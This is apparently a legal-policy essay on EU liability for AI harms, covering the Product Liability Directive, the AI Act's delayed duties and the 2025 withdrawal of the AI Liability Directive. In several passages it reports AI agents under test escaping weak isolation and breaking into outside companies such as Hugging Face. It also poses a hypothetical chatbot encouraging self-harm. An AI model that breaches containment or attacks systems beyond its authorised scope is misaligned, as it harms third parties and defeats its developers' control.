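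The chatbot's user can rely on the same recital, which says that software is a product and can cause damage "through its execution". The company will reply that the information injured him, not the software, and that identical words should not lead to liability just because a machine wrote them. But the chatbot produced its replies for a user who had said he was at risk, whereas the e-book contains the same words for every reader. He can argue that the software was defective because it failed to detect the danger and change its behaviour. It is foreseeable that people in distress will use chatbots, and an on-screen warning would not make a defective chatbot safe.

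His argument seems stronger, but the Directive does not settle the point, and no court can have applied it to a chatbot yet. His argument would be weaker if the chatbot had only answered a factual question wrongly, because the complaint would then be about the content, as it was with the newspaper.

He also has to prove causation, and his depression is another possible explanation for the injury. If the court accepts that the chatbot was defective because it encouraged self-harm, he can argue that self-harm is the kind of injury such a defect typically causes. He can also argue that causation is excessively difficult to prove and that the chatbot was a likely cause. The company may ask the court to reduce his compensation under Article 13 on the ground that he was partly at fault. National courts would have to decide whether a seriously ill person's act counts as fault.

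### A system sold in 2025 and changed in 2027

The 1985 Directive covers a product sold in 2025 even after an ordinary update, but a substantial modification may change which Directive applies. Where the product's safety rules set no threshold for such a modification, Article 4 of the revised Directive requires that the change affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, alter the nature of the existing hazard or increase the risk.

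A robot sold in 2025 to patrol empty houses with a camera remains an old product if an update in 2027 improves its night vision. If the update instead makes it carry hot drinks to people, it has a new purpose and can scald someone. Under recital 39, such a product counts as new, and recital 40 treats it as made available on the market when the modification takes place. A guest scalded in 2027 could then rely on the new presumptions, and the ten-year limit for claims would run from the update.

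This result depends largely on the recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them. Article 17 restarts the ten-year period for modified products, but no article expressly brings a modified older product under the new Directive. A court would probably follow the recitals, since the restarted period would otherwise make little sense. Jones Day also expects changes after the start date to bring older products under the new law, but it mentions any "update" alongside substantial modifications. That is broader than recital 40.

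Recital 40 applies the same rule when a substantial modification results from an AI system's continuous learning. If the patrol robot receives no update but gradually learns to open doors, and lets a toddler out onto a staircase, the claimant may struggle to show when it became a new product, especially if the robot kept no record of what it learned. The manufacturer can also argue that it foresaw such learning in its risk assessment. That would keep the robot under the 1985 Directive, but would make it harder to explain why nobody had prevented a known risk.

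### Breaches of the AI Act and the 2026 delay

The AI Act can help a claimant use the presumption of defectiveness for breaches of mandatory safety requirements. Software that ranks emergency calls is a high-risk system under the Act. Suppose it ranks a stroke patient as non-urgent, and the delay leaves her disabled. If she proves that the software fell short of the Act's accuracy requirements, the court should presume a defect, because those requirements aim to prevent such injuries. Proving only that the software was not registered would not be enough. Under Recital 46, a product that lacks legally required means of logging its operation should also be presumed defective.

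The AI omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, deferred the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A company that releases the emergency software in spring 2027 does not yet have to meet the accuracy and logging requirements, so the patient cannot rely on a breach of them.

The delay will affect some products even after it ends. Article 111 of the AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A patient injured in 2029 by software released in 2027 may therefore still be unable to show a breach of those duties. The company may also have fewer records to disclose, because the Act did not yet require it to create them.

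The delay makes the patient's claim harder to prove, but she can still use the other four presumptions. She can rely on breaches of safety laws already in force, such as the medical device rules if they cover the software. She can also argue that the public was entitled to expect reliable emergency software in 2027, whatever the AI Act required at the time.

### Which countries are ready

In August 2026, ahead of the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished transposing the directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft legislation. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

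Hungary was the first to transpose the directive, in December 2025, and its law limits the defence of undiscoverable defects for medicines. Germany followed in October 2026. Its parliament had scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, on the parliament's website). According to Januschewsky, parliament passed the law that day and the official gazette published it on 27 October.

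Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament only on 23 October. Consultation ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website on 4 December. If Austria misses the deadline, a person injured there by a product released on 9 December cannot simply invoke the Directive against the manufacturer, because directives bind states, not private companies. An Austrian court would have to apply existing national law, reading it in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

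## The withdrawal and the dispute over what is left uncovered

The full European Parliament never voted on the AI Liability Directive. Discussions stopped while the EU finished the AI Act and resumed after the Commission circulated an updated text of the directive in July 2024. On 21 January 2025, Axel Voss, the German centre-right member responsible for the proposal, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. A six-week consultation began on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). On 11 February, the Commission published a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal.

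The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for the withdrawal. It added that it would consider another proposal or a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The directive was one of 37 proposals on the list, and Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) described the move as a surprise.

Voss called the plan a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). The Commission had said the file could stay open if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it (Euronews, 2025). Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee then voted to keep working on the proposal (Digital Watch, *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*).

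That vote went against the committee's rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative responsible for drafting its position. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* quotes his draft opinion, in which he called the directive "premature and unnecessary". The committee later agreed with him and recommended rejection on 20 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that Voss and Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, asked the Commission to update the directive and include it in a package of digital laws planned for the end of the year. The Commission instead formally withdrew the directive on 6 October.

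The dispute resumed a year later, after AI agents broke into outside companies during tests. Members of Parliament asked for the directive's revival in a written question to the Commission (E-10-2026-003743) and again in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal in that debate, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

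### Why Parliament did not sue

The limits on withdrawing a proposal come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v Commission* (2015), case C-409/13. The Commission had proposed a faster procedure for giving financial assistance to non-EU countries. It withdrew the proposal when Parliament and the Council were about to agree on a version that still required a separate law for each grant of assistance, which would have defeated the proposal's purpose. The Council challenged the withdrawal before the Court and lost.

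The Court held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal until the Council acts on it, but that this power is not a veto. The Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons. If either challenges the withdrawal, the Commission must support those reasons with "cogent evidence or arguments", and the Court can annul the decision.

The Court did not say in its judgment whether a lack of agreement is a good enough reason to withdraw a proposal. In the earlier case, the lawmakers were close to a deal that the Commission thought would ruin its proposal, whereas in 2025 the Commission expected no deal. Cristina Frattone wrote in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Court would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. The Commission could point to the eight months' notice it had given, but Parliament could reply that the Commission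 had given up almost four months before Voss's first draft was due.

On 3 December 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly against suing over the withdrawal, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*. The centre-right opposed a lawsuit, and progressive members held back to avoid harming another case.

That other case is presumably Parliament's lawsuit over a proposal on technology patents, which the Commission withdrew at the same time. The full Parliament had backed it by 334 votes to 294 in November, according to Euronews (2025). Parliament's position was stronger in that case because it had already adopted its own version of the patents law, whereas it had taken no position on AI liability. An agreement between the two institutions requires the Commission to explain a withdrawal in detail once Parliament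 has taken a position at first reading, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) noted.

The ruling in the patents case may show how much evidence of deadlock the Commission needs to withdraw a proposal, but ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament's suit against European Commission's decision* (2026) predicted no ruling before 2027.

### Pressure from the United States

In the October 2026 debate, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Donald Trump, as Stanciuc reported. This suspicion stems largely from timing, since US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day the Commission adopted its work programme.

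The speech is very unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission's list gave a reason for each of the 37 proposals and officials must have prepared it before Vance spoke. Longer-running pressure is harder to rule out. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* said the decision came during a period of pressure from large technology companies after the 2024 US election, but added that the directive had always been "on shaky ground".

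There is good evidence for that last point. National diplomats had been indifferent to the proposal since 2022, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Work in the Council paused under Hungary's presidency in the second half of 2024. Even Voss, while defending the directive, said lawmakers should consider dropping it if they could not make it useful to businesses, consumers or member states, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

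This weakness explains why the directive was easy to drop, but not why the Commission dropped it just as work was resuming. Poland, which took over the Council presidency in January 2025, had made the directive one of its priorities, according to Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus*. The Commission's campaign to simplify digital law fits the timing better. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Parliament in April 2025 that the EU had to implement the AI Act and simplify existing rules before proposing new ones, according to Euronews (2025). US pressure may have strengthened that campaign, but the evidence that it did is mostly a matter of timing.

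### Whether governments would have agreed

Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that nobody expected an agreement soon. His account was plausible. The Commission had written in 2022 that member states are reluctant to reform private law together unless they see a clear benefit for the internal market, and more than two years later their governments had held only preliminary discussions.

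However, the Council and Parliament had spent much of that time waiting for the AI Act. The Council published member states' comments on the proposal in October 2024, four months before the Commission announced the withdrawal. Neither institution had adopted a position, so they had never tried to negotiate a compromise. The Commission's forecast that they would not agree looked more plausible after Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejection in May 2025, but it has no bearing on whether injured people need the law.

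### Whether existing laws are enough

The internal market committee relied on the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive in its opinion, and argued that the EU should see how they work first. Síkela said only that the two laws cover certain aspects of liability. Benifei replied that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, and that fault and causation remain difficult to prove when an AI system acts autonomously.

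The Product Liability Directive does compensate victims, but it covers fewer of them than the withdrawn proposal would have:

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | People and companies | People only |
| Harms | Any harm that national law compensates, which may include discrimination and financial loss | Death, injury, damage to property not used only for work, and loss of private data |
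| Defendants | Anyone whose fault influenced an AI system's output, including businesses that use AI | Manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers |
| Disclosure | Before or during a lawsuit, and also from third parties, but only for high-risk systems | Only during a lawsuit and between its parties, but for any product |

National law generally governs claims for harm from AI where the Product Liability Directive does not apply (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

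A job applicant rejected by a recruitment filter cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have given her disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation, as long as no manager had made the decision. A September 2024 study by the European Parliament's research service listed discrimination among the gaps the proposal would fill, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

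She can still sue the employer. Under EU equality law, once she shows facts that suggest sex discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Data protection law also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision. But the employer may know little about how the filter works, and she has no comparable rights against the company that built it.

National courts also differ in how they treat such systems. Frattone contrasted a German court, which in 2014 let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret, with a Dutch court, which in 2020 found that an automated system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights.

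The withdrawal also affects people injured by a sound product that somebody used carelessly. Suppose a warehouse runs a driverless forklift at night with the lights off, although the manual says its cameras need light. The forklift fails to stop and breaks a visiting courier's foot. The courier has no product claim, because the forklift was not defective and the warehouse did not make it. He can sue the warehouse for carelessness, but he has to prove the forklift would have detected him with the lights on.

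If the forklift's detection system counted as high-risk, the withdrawn proposal would have let the claimant request its logs before suing. The court would also have presumed that the darkness led to the failure, unless he could reasonably prove this himself. The warehouse could have rebutted the presumption by showing that he stepped out from behind a pallet too late for any camera to help. If the system was not high-risk, the proposal would have given him no right to the logs, and he would have needed to convince the court that proof was excessively difficult for the presumption to apply.

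His chances now depend on the country. A Croatian court might presume causation by treating the forklift as a dangerous thing. Courts that presume fault would help him less, because his main difficulty is proving causation. Elsewhere, a judge may, but need not, accept that darkness typically causes camera-guided machines to fail.

Companies that AI agents attack cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. If the same happened to a firm in Munich, and it spent EUR 200,000 on repairing its systems and lost a week's business, it could not recover either loss under the Directive. The Directive may not cover the agents anyway, since the developer was still testing them and may not have put them on the market.

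Companies could have used the withdrawn directive, but it would probably not have helped this one much. A general-purpose agent under test is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the firm could not have demanded the developer's records. The firm could probably prove, without a presumption, that weak isolation let the agents out. It would be harder to show how a careful developer would have isolated them, and the directive left that standard to other laws. The AI Act may not supply it, because the Act largely exempts testing before release.

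The firm would also have to show that national law covers its loss. German law generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and it may not treat deleted data as damaged property. A firm in Paris would find this easier because French law compensates financial loss caused by any fault.

Existing EU law therefore leaves gaps, and the withdrawn directive would have narrowed some of them for the job applicant and the courier. It would have done least for the hacked company, although attacks of this kind revived the debate.

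### Costs and gains for European firms

Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, accused the Greens and Socialists of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Kokalari's argument has to be that the withdrawn directive would have made that lag worse, since it never took effect and so cannot have caused it.

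In 2022, the European Commission predicted the opposite, citing the 2020 survey in which 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an obstacle. That figure does not separate companies that found the rules unclear from those that feared having to pay. A law that made the rules clearer and claims easier to win might have encouraged some of these companies and deterred others.

The Commission also relied on an economic study, which concluded that harmonising parts of AI liability would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. The Commission estimated that the directive would add about EUR 500 million to 1.1 billion in market value. If it used the same percentages, the affected market was worth only around EUR 10 to 16 billion. That estimate would predate the wide use of chatbots and would be a poor guide to the market in 2026.

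The forecast also assumed that national laws on AI liability would diverge without the directive. The internal market committee's draft opinion criticised the Commission's assessment for relying on hypothetical scenarios instead of real-world data.

The directive would have removed only part of any cost that differing national laws impose on firms, because it left fault and damage to those laws. Frattone wrote in Verfassungsblog that companies would still have needed experts in each country's law, and that victims would have gained more than businesses. The Commission's figures support the claim that 27 sets of rules cost firms money, but they are poor evidence of how much this directive would have saved.

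Virkkunen argued for withdrawal on the grounds that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She prefers regulations to directives. But her argument supports replacing the directive with a regulation, as Hacker had proposed, whereas withdrawal alone leaves all 27 national systems in place.

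Many more European firms buy AI, often from American companies, than develop it, and the buyers may have to pay when it harms somebody. Opponents of new rules also tend to overlook this. Kai Zenner, who advises Voss, argued in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that developers are usually best placed to manage the risk and should share the liability. Clear rules would also let insurers price that liability. The argument is reasonable but no better tested than Kokalari's.

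### The demands for a new law

Only some of the members of Parliament who want liability rules want the 2022 text back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, asked the Commission to bring back the directive. Van Sparrentak wants an act that also covers the testing and development of AI, which is closer to what the hacked firm would need.

Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software like a charger when a defect injures someone. It also treats them alike when the victim is a company, which gets no compensation under the Directive even if a charger burns down its office.

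Others would go further than the withdrawn proposal. Voss wants an international inspection system for AI, with compulsory testing, incident reports and liability requirements. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In November 2026, Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar titled *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026).

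The most detailed alternative is *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study Parliament published in July 2025. The director of a European research centre on robotics and AI regulation wrote it for the legal affairs committee. The study found that neither the Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal deals adequately with high-risk AI, and recommended strict liability for those systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

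However, the study uses the AI Act's definition of high-risk, so its scheme would have the same limits that Hacker criticised in the disclosure rules. The scheme would probably not cover a general-purpose agent that escapes from a test.

The Commission has so far defended the existing laws. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. Parliament can ask for a new liability law, as it did in 2020, but only the Commission can propose one.
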